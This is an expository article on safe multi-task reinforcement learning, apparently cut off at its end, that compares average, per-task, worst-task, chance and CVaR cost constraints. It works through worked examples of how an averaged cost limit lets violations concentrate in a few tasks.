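# Average versus per-task safety constraints in multi-task reinforcement learning

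## Background: reinforcement learning with a cost limit and many tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to maximize its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts something unwanted such as collisions, and sets a limit on the agent's total cost. This limit is easy to state for one task but ambiguous for many, because it could apply to each task separately or to the average across tasks.

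Suppose a robot delivers parcels in ten office buildings. Its reward is the number of parcels it delivers in a shift, its cost is the number of times it bumps into something, and its owner sets a limit of 5 collisions a shift. If the robot averages 2 collisions a shift in nine of the buildings and 32 in the tenth, which has narrow corridors, its average across all ten is exactly 5. The robot therefore meets a limit on the average across buildings but badly violates one that applies to each building. The owner has to choose between these limits, and robots trained under them can behave quite differently.

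### One task with a cost limit

A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, which for the robot means one shift. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of reinforcement learning as maximising the expected discounted return. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a policy π, J_r(π) is the average of this sum over all the ways the episode could go, and J_c(π) is the same quantity with costs in place of rewards.

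A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward, a cost and a cost limit d. The problem is then, in the form that *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as standard:

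maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety requirement, including limits that must hold at every step and limits that must hold with probability one. It lists the limit on expected cumulative cost described above among the most popular.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) points out that the cost limit has to be on the same scale as J_c, and that many benchmark tasks limit the plain sum of costs over an episode, while the theory uses the discounted sum. For example, an agent that accumulates 25 units of cost evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of only about 2.5 when γ is 0.99. Applying a limit of 25 to the discounted sum would therefore allow roughly ten times the intended cost.

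Even with a single task, the constraint also applies to an average. J_c(π) is an expectation over episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well under the usual benchmark limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit. They found the same pattern in trained policies. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) reached a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. So even a limit that holds separately in every building only limits the average cost of a shift there.

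### The multiplier as a price on cost

The usual way to teach an agent to respect the limit is to penalize it for cost. Suppose the robot has two routes through one building. The fast route delivers 10 parcels and causes 8 collisions per shift, while the slow route delivers 6 parcels and causes 2 collisions. If the limit is an expected 5 collisions per shift, the robot does best by tossing a coin at the start of each shift to choose its route, which gives an expected 8 parcels and 5 collisions.

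The Lagrangian turns the limit into a charge:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of cost. With λ fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on that. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the popularity of the expected-cost form. When λ is 0, the fast route scores higher, 10 against 6. When λ is 1, the slow route scores higher, 9 against 7.

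Nobody needs to guess the price in advance, because a procedure called dual ascent finds it by repeating two steps:

1. Find a policy π that maximises L(π, λ) at the current price.
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.

Training raises the penalty weight when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it when the policy stays below. In practice, it takes only a few steps towards a better policy between adjustments.

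For any penalty weight, the best penalised value is at least as high as the best reward within the limit, because a policy that keeps to the limit incurs no net penalty. Each weight therefore gives an upper bound on the reward the constrained agent can achieve. For the robot, the bound is 10 parcels at a weight of 0, 9 at a weight of 1, and 8 at a weight of two thirds, where the two routes tie. The coin toss also achieves 8 parcels within the limit, so the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum. When these are equal, strong duality holds.

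It is not obvious that strong duality holds for CMDPs in general, because it usually depends on convexity, and J_r and J_c are not convex functions of the policy. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved it for bounded rewards by optimising over occupation measures instead of policies. A policy's occupation measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost are both linear in this measure. A weighted average of two policies' measures is always the measure of some policy, so the set of possible measures is convex and the problem becomes a linear program. The proof allows several constraints, each with its own multiplier.

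Paternain and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the limit with a safety margin ξ greater than zero: J_c(π) ≤ d − ξ. The robot's slow route has a margin of 3. If strong duality holds, the optimal multiplier is at most the reward that the agent would give up by switching from the constrained optimum to the policy with margin ξ, divided by ξ. For the robot, this bound is (8 − 6)/3, or two thirds, which happens to equal the optimal multiplier. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024), in *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, state a bound of this kind, inversely proportional to the margin, and use it to keep the multipliers in a fixed range during training. A small margin therefore allows a very large multiplier. In some settings, Slater's condition is needed only to bound the multiplier. *Learning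 Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which deals with long-run reward per step instead of discounted reward, proves strong duality without it.

In the robot example, when the multiplier is two thirds, the fast route, the slow route and every mixture of them have the same penalised reward of 8, so an agent that maximises this reward may well settle on the fast route and break the limit. Dual ascent keeps switching between the two routes, because the fast route exceeds the limit by 3 and raises the multiplier, then the slow route falls 3 below the limit and lowers it again. Collisions average 5 over the course of training, but neither policy has an expected cost of 5. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general difficulty. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in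 each of two regions, and no fixed set of multipliers makes it learn to do so. They prove that the behaviour produced during dual ascent meets the constraints in the long run with near-optimal reward, but that one cannot stop at some step and keep the current policy. They therefore keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use.

The guarantees are even weaker with neural networks. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on PointGoal1, three Lagrangian methods ended with mean costs between 47 and 55, although the limit was 25. Including a limit in the training objective doesn't ensure that the finished policy meets it, so the policy's costs need to be measured after training.

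### Many tasks, and whether the agent knows which one it is in

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) treats each task as a separate CMDP. The tasks share states and actions but may differ in where episodes start, how actions change the state, what earns reward and what incurs cost. A task distribution gives the probability p_i of meeting task i. If a robot works in ten buildings and each building is a task, p_i might be one tenth for each building, or proportional to the number of shifts the robot works there. The tasks can also form a continuum, for example when a friction coefficient varies over a range.

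The designer partly decides what counts as a task. In the benchmark runs of Tetteh and Fleming, every reset of the simulator draws a new layout of obstacles. One could call each layout a separate task, or treat all the layouts as one task with a random start. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers the extreme case of treating every random seed as a task, and rejects it because nobody controls the randomness of the real world in that way. The choice matters for safety because a per-task limit protects only against differences that someone has chosen to treat as differences between tasks.

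A task-aware policy receives the identity of the task, or can infer it, and can act differently in each task, while a task-blind policy must act the same way in all of them. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) calls these policies "context-conditioned" and "context-oblivious", and uses a three-state example to show how a task-blind policy can fall short. From the same starting state, the same action earns a reward of 10 in one task and 1 in another, so no single choice is best in both. The paper proves that a policy optimal in every task is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the task.

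How much an agent benefits from knowing which task it faces varies. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths without telling it the length, and it completed around 40% fewer episodes than agents trained on one length each. Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of learning 64 tasks at once. Adding the task's features to the input clearly helped a simulated walker in fluids of varying viscosity, but made no meaningful difference to mean performance on a swinging pendulum.

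A policy can also shift between the two kinds during a run. If the robot can recognise a building from its walls, it needs no label. If it has a memory, it may infer the building from what happens when it moves. Beck and colleagues describe this case by treating the task as a hidden part of the state. Until the robot has gathered enough evidence, though, it is no better informed than a task-blind policy and can collide with things.

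For a task-aware policy, the whole collection of tasks folds into one larger CMDP. Put the task's label into the state, so that the state records both the robot's position and the building it is in. At the start of each episode, draw task i with probability p_i. The label then stays fixed until the episode ends, and the transitions, rewards and costs are those of task i. The idea goes back to *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), and the survey of zero-shot generalisation sets out the version with the label inside the state. (Papers often shorten "contextual Markov decision process" to CMDP as well, which invites confusion with the constrained kind.)

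Everything above about multipliers and duality applies to the larger process. Its expected cost is the average of the tasks' expected costs, weighted by p_i, so an ordinary limit on it is an average constraint. A per-task constraint instead limits each task's expected cost separately. The single multiplier for the ordinary limit responds only to the average. If there are 2 collisions in each of nine buildings and 32 in the tenth, J_c − d is zero and the multiplier does not change.

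The blending argument behind strong duality can fail for task-blind policies, because the label is still part of the state but the policy cannot use it. Reproducing a blend of two policies may need a different third policy in each building, and a blind policy without memory cannot act as more than one of them. One solution is to pick one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and keep it throughout, a method Ni and Kamgarpour also use. Another is to restrict the problem. Zeng and colleagues, who look for one policy for all tasks, assume that the tasks differ only in their rewards, so the policy moves through the states in the same way in each.

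### Multi-task learning and meta-learning

Multi-task learning and meta-learning both train agents on many tasks. In multi-task learning, the agent then uses its trained policy without further changes. In meta-learning, training produces a starting policy, or a whole learning procedure, which then adapts to the task at hand from a small amount of experience. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a well-known method, learns starting parameters from which a few further training steps give a good policy. RL², another method, trains a network that adapts by using its memory of earlier steps and episodes.

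The benchmark in *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with test sets for both familiar and new tasks. In MT10, the agent trains on ten tasks, receives a label for each, and is tested on the same ten. In ML10, it trains on ten tasks and then has to adapt to five others. A label for a new task would be of little use, because the agent has never trained with that label.

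A meta-learning agent can cause harm while it adapts to a new task. McLean and colleagues give their agents ten episodes to adapt before scoring begins, which is reasonable when the score is a success rate, but a delivery robot could hit people during those episodes. A cost limit in meta-learning can therefore apply to the starting policy, to the policies the agent tries while it adapts, or to the final policy. Ni and Kamgarpour allow violations during training in a simulator, then require every policy the agent tries on the real task to be within the limit. They also note that, during training, some earlier constrained meta-learning methods limit cost in expectation over the tasks, while others limit it in every task.

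## What each requirement says, and how they are related

In the formulas below, C_i is a policy's expected cost in task i, and p_i is the task's probability, as before. The limit d is common to all tasks, and d_i applies only to task i.

The running example has ten equally likely tasks and an expected cost limit of 1. A policy has an expected cost of 0 in nine tasks and 10 in the other. It meets the average requirement, because its average expected cost is 1, but it violates the per-task requirement in the tenth task.

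### Six requirements on the same costs

The average constraint weights each task's expected cost by the task's probability:

Σ p_i C_i ≤ d

The ten costs average exactly 1, so the policy passes. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study a limit of this kind in contextual bandits. In these problems, an agent sees the current situation (the context), picks one action and then observes that action's reward and cost. In one experiment, the agent observes a simulated drone's payload and starting state, then chooses one of six controllers. The drone may overshoot its target height by at most 1.75 cm on average. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh point out that the best policy under an average limit may exceed the limit in some contexts if it stays below it in others.

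*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) uses an average limit in meta-learning. Each adaptation step applies the cost limit within one task, but the outer step, which updates the starting policy, limits only an average over the sampled tasks. A policy can satisfy that average while lying outside several tasks' constraint sets, so the formula is weaker than Cho and Sun's description of the outer step as finding the intersection of those sets.

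When tasks have separate limits, one can average the differences between costs and limits:

Σ p_i (C_i − d_i) ≤ 0

*A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this average to measure constraint violation over a sequence of tasks, giving each task equal weight. Slack under a loose limit can then make up for a violation of a strict one. Suppose a robot may have 20 collisions a shift in a warehouse but none in a hospital. If it has 12 in the warehouse and 8 in the hospital, its average violation is zero.

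The per-task constraint rules out such trades:

C_i ≤ d_i for every task i

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, impose the per-task constraint on the starting policy, before any adaptation. That policy must therefore be safe in every task, which is possible only if the tasks are simultaneously feasible. They allow costs to exceed each limit by a tolerance, which they set to zero for strict safety. In their experiments, they report the average reward but the maximum cost across tasks.

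Zeng and colleagues put separate lower and upper bounds on the reward in each task. A lower bound on reward is equivalent to a per-task cost limit. If the reward r at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the cost is defined as 1 − r, then a discounted return of at least ℓ_i means a discounted cost of at most 1/(1 − γ) − ℓ_i.

If every task has the same limit, the per-task constraint is the same as the worst-task constraint:

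max C_i ≤ d

A designer who can tolerate some unsafe tasks may instead limit their share:

P(C_i > d_i) ≤ ε

Here P is the probability under the task distribution. With ε = 0.1, the policy in the running example passes, and it would still pass if its cost in the tenth task were 10,000. Limits of this form are called chance constraints. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies the case ε = 0, in which a model must keep its loss under a threshold with probability one over the data.

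Conditional value at risk (CVaR) over tasks takes the size of the violations into account. It is the mean cost over the worst share α of the tasks, and a designer can require it to be at most d. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks to zero it approaches the cost of the worst task. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applies CVaR to each task's expected return, where the worst tasks have the lowest values. For costs, as for the losses in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023), the worst tasks have the highest values. That paper's α is a confidence level, so its α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 here.

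With only a few tasks, the worst share may have to include part of a task or part of a group of tied tasks. In the running example, the worst 20% consists of the task with cost 10 and one task's worth of the zeros, so its mean is 5. Greenberg and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all values beyond a quantile, and they assume continuous distributions when they derive their training method. Applied directly to the ten tasks, that definition goes wrong. The cut-off for the worst 20% is a cost of 0, every task reaches it, and the mean comes out as 1. A formula that handles ties is

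CVaR_α = the minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) Σ p_i (C_i − t)₊ ]

where (x)₊, the positive part of x, is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The positive part also gives the last requirement, zero expected positive-part violation:

Σ p_i (C_i − d_i)₊ = 0

In the running example, the tenth task exceeds its limit by 9 and the nine tasks below the limit count as zero, so the weighted sum is 0.9. Without the positive part, the nine tasks' slack of 1 each would cancel the excess, and the sum would be zero.

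| Requirement | Value for the ten costs | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Every task at most 1 | 10 in one task | No |
| Worst task at most 1 | 10 | No |
| Share of tasks above 1 at most ε | 0.1 | Only if ε is at least 0.1 |
| CVaR over the worst 50% at most 1 | 2 | No |
| CVaR over the worst 20% at most 1 | 5 | No |
| Expected positive-part violation equal to 0 | 0.9 | No |

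The per-task result would change if the designer gave the tenth task its own limit of 10.

### Which requirements imply which

If C_i ≤ d_i in every task, multiplying each inequality by p_i and adding them up gives Σ p_i C_i ≤ Σ p_i d_i. The per-task constraint therefore implies an average constraint whose limit is the average of the per-task limits. When every per-task limit equals d, that average is also d. The average constraint does not imply the per-task constraint, as the running example shows.

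In the reverse direction, a policy that satisfies the average constraint is guaranteed to satisfy a per-task constraint only for some set of limits averaging at most d, because one can take each task's actual cost as its limit. These limits depend on the policy that training produces, whereas in a per-task constraint the designer fixes them in advance.

Averaging the constraint also changes the number of multipliers. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) shows that, in language model fine-tuning, replacing a limit on every example with a limit on the mean leaves a single multiplier. In the problem Boero and colleagues study, each data point has its own multiplier.

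Requiring the expected positive-part violation to be zero is equivalent to requiring almost every task to satisfy its constraint. With finitely many tasks, the expectation is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero, which means that every task with positive probability is within its limit.

With a continuum of tasks, an expected excess of zero means that the violating tasks have total probability zero. If the tasks exceeding their limits by at least 1/n had a total probability q greater than zero, for any n, the expected excess would be at least q/n and so could not be zero. A robot trained for a range of friction coefficients could still violate its limit at exactly 0.5. This cannot happen if its cost varies continuously with friction and every part of the range has positive probability, because the robot would then also violate its limit at neighbouring values,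 which together have positive probability.

A limit on the share of violating tasks neither implies the average constraint nor follows from it. Suppose the cost limit is 1. If one task in ten has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, only 10% of the tasks are over the limit, but the average cost is 100. If nine tasks in ten have a cost of 1.1 and the tenth has a cost of 0.1, the average is exactly 1, but 90% of the tasks are over the limit.

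A CVaR of at most d keeps the average cost at or below d, because the mean cost over the worst share α of tasks is at least as high as the mean over all tasks. It also keeps the share of violating tasks below α, because if a share of α or more had costs above d, the mean over the worst α would also be above d. The worst-task constraint implies the CVaR constraint for every α, since no mean can exceed the maximum. With n equally likely tasks, the two constraints are identical when α is 1/n or smaller.

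### What an average limit guarantees when costs cannot be negative

An average constraint does limit how bad individual tasks can be, provided that no cost is negative. Let d be positive and let q be the total probability of the tasks whose cost is at least k times d. These tasks alone contribute at least q × kd to the average. The other tasks cannot bring it down, so

q × kd ≤ Σ p_i C_i ≤ d, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

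Under the average constraint, Markov's inequality implies that tasks with at least ten times the allowed cost d have a total probability of at most one tenth. Similarly, a single task with probability p and cost C must satisfy pC ≤ d, so its cost is at most d/p. In the running example, a task with probability 0.1 has cost 10d, which reaches both bounds exactly.

The d/p bound is weakest for rare tasks. If the delivery robot works equally often in ten buildings under an average limit of 5 collisions a shift, it can average at most 50 collisions a shift in any one building. For a building where it works one shift in a thousand, the bound is 5,000.

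Boero and colleagues write that constraints in expectation give no guarantee on how often violations occur or how large they can be at individual data points. Their losses are never negative, so the 1/k bound does limit how often large violations occur. They are right about small violations, because the bound is 100% at k = 1 and the example with nine costs of 1.1 comes close to that. They are also right about single points in a continuum, because each has probability zero and d/p then gives no bound.

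The average constraint is as strict as the per-task constraint when costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, because the average can then be zero only if almost every task has zero cost. In theory, a designer who wants no collisions can therefore constrain only the average. In practice, the trained policy will usually have a small positive average cost, which can again be concentrated in a few tasks.

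When there are several kinds of cost, a policy can meet every average limit and still break a limit in every task. Boero and colleagues note that a model can satisfy every constraint in expectation even though no region of the data satisfies them all. Suppose a robot works equally often in two buildings, with a limit of 1 on collisions and 1 on blocked doorways. In one building it has 2 collisions and blocks no doorways, and in the other it has no collisions and blocks 2 doorways. Both averages are 1, but the robot exceeds one limit in each building.

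### Why the bounds fail when costs can be negative

Both proofs fail if costs can be negative, because the other tasks can then lower the average. With the limit still at 1, if nine tasks have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of −80, the average is 1, but 90% of the tasks have ten times the limit, where the 1/k bound would allow 10%. If instead nine tasks have a cost of −99 and the tenth has a cost of 901, the average is still 1, but the tenth task far exceeds the d/p bound of 10. Sufficiently negative costs on the other tasks allow a violation of any size.

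If no cost can fall below −m, weaker bounds remain. Adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative, and repeating the two arguments gives

P(C_i ≥ t) ≤ (d + m)/(t + m) for any t above d

C_i ≤ (d + (1 − p_i)m)/p_i

The two examples reach these bounds exactly, with m = 80 and m = 99.

Papers differ on whether costs can be negative. Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1 at each step and say that their theoretical results depend on costs not being negative. Ni and Kamgarpour give each step a safety value between −1 and 1 and require the discounted sum to be at least 0 in every task. Reversing the sign turns these values into costs that can be negative, with a limit of 0. With γ = 0.99, a task's discounted cost can range from −100 to 100. Because the limit applies to every task, a low cost in one task cannot offset a high cost in another. An average limit of 0 on the same costs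 would permit a cost of 100 in half of the tasks if the other half had −100.

The positive-part violation avoids this problem because it is never negative, even when costs are negative. If its expected value is η instead of zero, then by Markov's inequality, tasks that exceed their limits by t or more have a total probability of at most η/t.

### Four levels of averaging

Each C_i is an average over episodes, and the policy changes during training, so a cost limit can apply to a single episode (or a single response from a language model), to the average over episodes within a task, to the average over tasks, or to the average over rounds of training.

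A per-episode constraint limits the cost that actually occurs in each episode. In the strictest version, this limit must hold with probability one. *Safety by Design* (2026), which studies contextual bandits, requires only that the realised cost stay below a threshold with high probability, and its confidence level accounts for random fluctuations in the cost.

A high-probability guarantee can also cover the randomness of learning, as in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With at least the stated probability, every policy the agent tries has an expected cost within the limit, but individual episodes may still exceed it. Two systems can therefore both be "safe with 95% probability" even though one regularly has episodes over the limit.

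Without task labels, a log of episode costs may not show whether a policy violates a per-task limit. Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode of one task and no cost in the other nine tasks, while policy B has a cost of 10 in one out of ten episodes of every task. Pooled over all ten tasks, the two policies have the same distribution of episode costs, with 90% of episodes at 0 and 10% at 10. But policy B satisfies a per-task limit of 1 because its expected cost is 1 in every task, while policy A violates the limit because its expected cost is 10 in one task.

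CVaR is ambiguous in the same way, because it can be taken over episodes or over tasks. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) applies it to the cost of episodes within one task. Greenberg and colleagues apply it to tasks, and they train on every episode from the worst tasks, including the good episodes. For policy B, CVaR is 1 over the worst 10% of tasks and 10 over the worst 10% of episodes.

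Rounds of training bring in a different kind of offsetting. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to add up violations over the rounds k = 1, …, K, where C^k is the expected cost of the policy in round k:

signed sum: Σ (C^k − d)

positive-part sum: Σ (C^k − d)₊

A bound on the positive-part sum implies the same bound on the signed sum, but the reverse is false because safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the signed sum. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls these offsets error cancellations and traces them to the switching between safe and unsafe policies already seen in dual ascent, which can leave a signed sum of zero. The paper proves that an algorithm with added regularisation keeps the positive-part sum growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

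The effect also appears in experiments. Pandit and colleagues compared their method, which sets the weight of the safety penalty from current estimates alone, with two methods whose weight depends on accumulated signed violations. On the drone and on a simulated building, their method had 6 to 9 times less positive-part violation over the run. This measure still averages over contexts within each round, so a policy with no recorded violation could exceed the limit for some payloads. Pandit and colleagues therefore also analyse a stricter version that applies the limit to each round's context.

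### Where to take the positive part

The stage at which one takes the positive part determines which violations can cancel. Consider two rounds of training on two equally likely tasks, with a limit of 1. In the first round, the policy has a cost of 8 in half of its episodes in one task and no cost anywhere else. In the second round, it has no cost at all. The average violation then depends on the stage:

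- After averaging everything, the mean cost is 1 and the violation is 0.
- After averaging within each round, the first round has a mean of 2, and the violation is 0.5 when averaged over the two rounds.
- After averaging within each task in each round, one task has a mean of 4, and the average violation is 0.75.
- For each episode separately, half of the episodes in that task exceed the limit by 7, and the average violation is 0.875.

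This order holds in general. Let X be the cost of a random episode in a task, with expected value C. The positive part (X − d)₊ is always at least X − d and always at least 0. Taking expectations, E[(X − d)₊] is at least C − d and at least 0, so

E[(X − d)₊] ≥ (C − d)₊

The same argument works for averages over tasks and over rounds.

Clipping each sampled cost (replacing it with the amount by which it exceeds the limit, or with zero if it doesn't) is therefore stricter than clipping the task's expected cost. If the clipped samples must average zero, almost every episode must be within the limit. Pandit and colleagues point out that applying earlier bandit methods to clipped costs would remove cancellation but impose a different and more pessimistic constraint.

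The distinction matters when estimating violations from data. Suppose a robot has 0 collisions in half of its shifts in a building and 2 in the other half, and the limit is an expected 1 per shift. Its expected cost is exactly at the limit, so its true positive-part violation is 0. Clipping each shift's excess separately gives an estimate of 0.5 on average. Averaging two shifts before clipping gives 0.25, and averaging four gives about 0.19. Estimating a per-task violation therefore requires several episodes from the same task, and even then the estimate tends to be too high near the limit. Similarly, clipping the cost of each response from a language model limits single responses, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost for each prompt.

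### A worst-task cost limit is not a worst-task reward objective

The phrase "worst task" also appears in work that has no cost limit. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) gives the standard objective in multi-task learning as the average return over tasks. Greenberg and colleagues describe a common alternative, the max-min objective, which looks for the policy with the highest expected return in its worst task:

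maximise over π the minimum over i of R_i(π)

where R_i(π) is the expected return in task i. A worst-task cost limit leaves the reward objective alone and restricts which policies are allowed. Xu and Zhu, for example, maximise the average reward after adaptation while limiting the cost in every task.

A max-min objective and a worst-task limit can favour opposite policies. Suppose a cautious robot delivers 10 parcels in one building and 2 in another, with no collisions in either. A reckless robot delivers 6 in each, with 9 collisions in each. The max-min objective ranks the reckless robot higher because its worst building gets 6 deliveries instead of 2. But a worst-task limit of 5 collisions rules it out.

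## How an averaged limit lets violations gather in a few tasks

Under an average constraint, the best policy may exceed the limit in some tasks, depending on how much reward extra cost brings in each. If extra cost brings more reward in one task than in the others, the policy with the highest average reward may incur all the cost allowed across tasks in that one task.

### One price for all tasks

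Let R_i be a policy's expected reward in task i and C_i its expected cost. The Lagrangian for an average constraint is then

L = Σ p_i (R_i − λC_i) + λd

A task-aware policy can choose its behaviour in each task separately, so for a given λ the best policy maximises R_i − λC_i in every task. It accepts more cost in a task as long as each extra unit brings more than λ in extra reward. The limit d affects this choice only through λ, which training adjusts until the average cost meets d. If extra cost in a task still brings more than λ per unit when the cost reaches d, the policy will exceed d in that task.

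An averaged limit is a single constraint, so all tasks share one multiplier. Zeng and colleagues instead use a separate multiplier for each bound on each task's reward. In their policy update, task i has a weight of 1/N + λ_i − ν_i, where N is the number of tasks, and λ_i and ν_i are the multipliers for the task's lower and upper bounds. A task that falls below its lower bound gains weight, even if the other tasks are doing well. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, using a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state.

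### A ten-task example

Suppose an agent faces ten equally likely tasks and can tell which one it is in. Its average cost must not exceed 1. In each task it can mix two behaviours, a safe one with no reward and no cost, and a fast one with a cost of 10. The fast behaviour earns a reward of 10 in nine of the tasks and 30 in the tenth.

Let x_i be the share of episodes in task i in which the agent uses the fast behaviour. Each task counts for a tenth of the average, so always using the fast behaviour in one task adds 1 to the average cost. It adds 1 to the average reward in any of the first nine tasks and 3 in the tenth. The problem is therefore

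maximise x_1 + … + x_9 + 3x_10 subject to x_1 + … + x_10 ≤ 1

with every x_i between 0 and 1. This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be divided. The solution is to start with the goods that have the highest value per unit of weight and continue until the bag is full. Here the tenth task comes first and fills the bag by itself. The best policy always uses the fast behaviour in the tenth task and never uses it elsewhere. Its average reward is 3.0 and its average cost is exactly 1, but its cost in the tenth task is 10, ten times the limit. Using the fast behaviour in one episode out of ten in every task would also have an average cost of 1, but would earn only 1.2.

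The dual confirms that no policy can do better. At a price of λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is

g(λ) = λ + 9 max(0, 1 − λ) + max(0, 3 − λ)

If λ is below 1, the fast behaviour is worth using in every task and g(λ) = 12 − 9λ, which is more than 3. If λ is above 3, the fast behaviour is not worth using in any task and g(λ) = λ, which is also more than 3. If λ is between 1 and 3, g(λ) is exactly 3. Every value of λ gives an upper bound on the reward available within the limit, so the optimum is 3.0.

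Dual ascent finds this policy quickly if the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. At first the agent uses the fast behaviour in every task, so the average cost is 10 and the multiplier rises by 0.1 × 9 to 0.9. The fast behaviour is still optimal in every task, so the multiplier rises again, to 1.8. The fast behaviour is now optimal only in the tenth task. The average cost is therefore exactly 1, which meets the limit, and the multiplier stays at 1.8. Training settles on a policy that leaves the tenth task at ten times the limit, whereas in the earlier example with two routes it kept switching between policies.

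The same pattern holds for other limits and rewards when each task offers this kind of choice. The agent allocates the allowed cost to tasks in order of reward per unit of cost, highest first. At most one task needs a mixture of the two behaviours, and every other task is at either its full cost or zero.

### What makes concentration worse

Violations can gather in one task even when the tasks differ only slightly. If the fast behaviour earned 10.1 in the tenth task instead of 30, the best policy would still incur all its cost there. Its average reward would be 1.01, compared with 1.001 if it spread the cost evenly across the tasks. The agent would incur ten times the limit in one task for less than 1% more reward.

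Tasks can differ in reward per unit of cost simply because they measure reward on different scales. Zeng and colleagues note that when reward magnitudes vary widely, a policy with the best average reward may do very well in some tasks by doing worse in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports widely varying rewards on standard benchmarks. With a cost limit of 20 in each task, a standard Lagrangian method earned a reward of 6,248 on a simulated humanoid, but only 1.81 on a task called Push and 2.62 on one called Button, with costs of about 20 in all three. These are total rewards, whereas the knapsack argument concerns the reward from an extra unit of cost. Still, an agent that maximised the plain average of these rewards would have little reason to use any of a shared cost allowance on Push or Button.

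Cost scales can differ too. Tetteh and Fleming train each task separately, with the same cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, a unit of cost is one type of violation at one step, while in the locomotion tasks it is one step above a speed threshold. A pooled limit would treat the two units as equally bad. Faulty measurement can have a similar effect. Suppose the fast behaviour earns a reward of 10 and causes ten collisions in each of ten tasks, but the sensor in the tenth task registers only a third of them. The tenth task then appears to offer three times as much reward per unit of cost, so the agent always uses the fast behaviour there.

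*CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles unequal scales by converting each task's rewards and costs to a range from 0 to 1. This makes the numbers easier to compare, but it is also a decision about how much cost in one task should count as equal to a given cost in another.

Rare tasks allow larger violations, as the d/p bound implies. Suppose the tenth task also offers a reckless behaviour with a reward of 300 and a cost of 100. If the task makes up a tenth of all episodes, the agent can be reckless in only one in ten of that task's episodes, and the task's expected cost stays at 10. If the task makes up only a hundredth of all episodes, the agent can always be reckless there. The average cost is still 1, but the cost in that task is now 100. A severe violation uses less of the allowance when the task is rarer, but rarity doesn't make the task more attractive, because the task's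 probability multiplies its reward and its cost equally.

Negative costs can have the same effect without any rare tasks. A designer might define cost to give credit for staying far from hazards. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten equally likely tasks with the reckless behaviour available in the tenth, the safe behaviour in the other nine has a cost of −10. Those nine costs add up to −90, so the agent can be reckless in every episode of the tenth task and still have an average cost of (100 − 90)/10 = 1. Its average reward rises from 3 to 30, and its cost in the tenth task rises from 10 to 100.

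### When concentration is mild or absent

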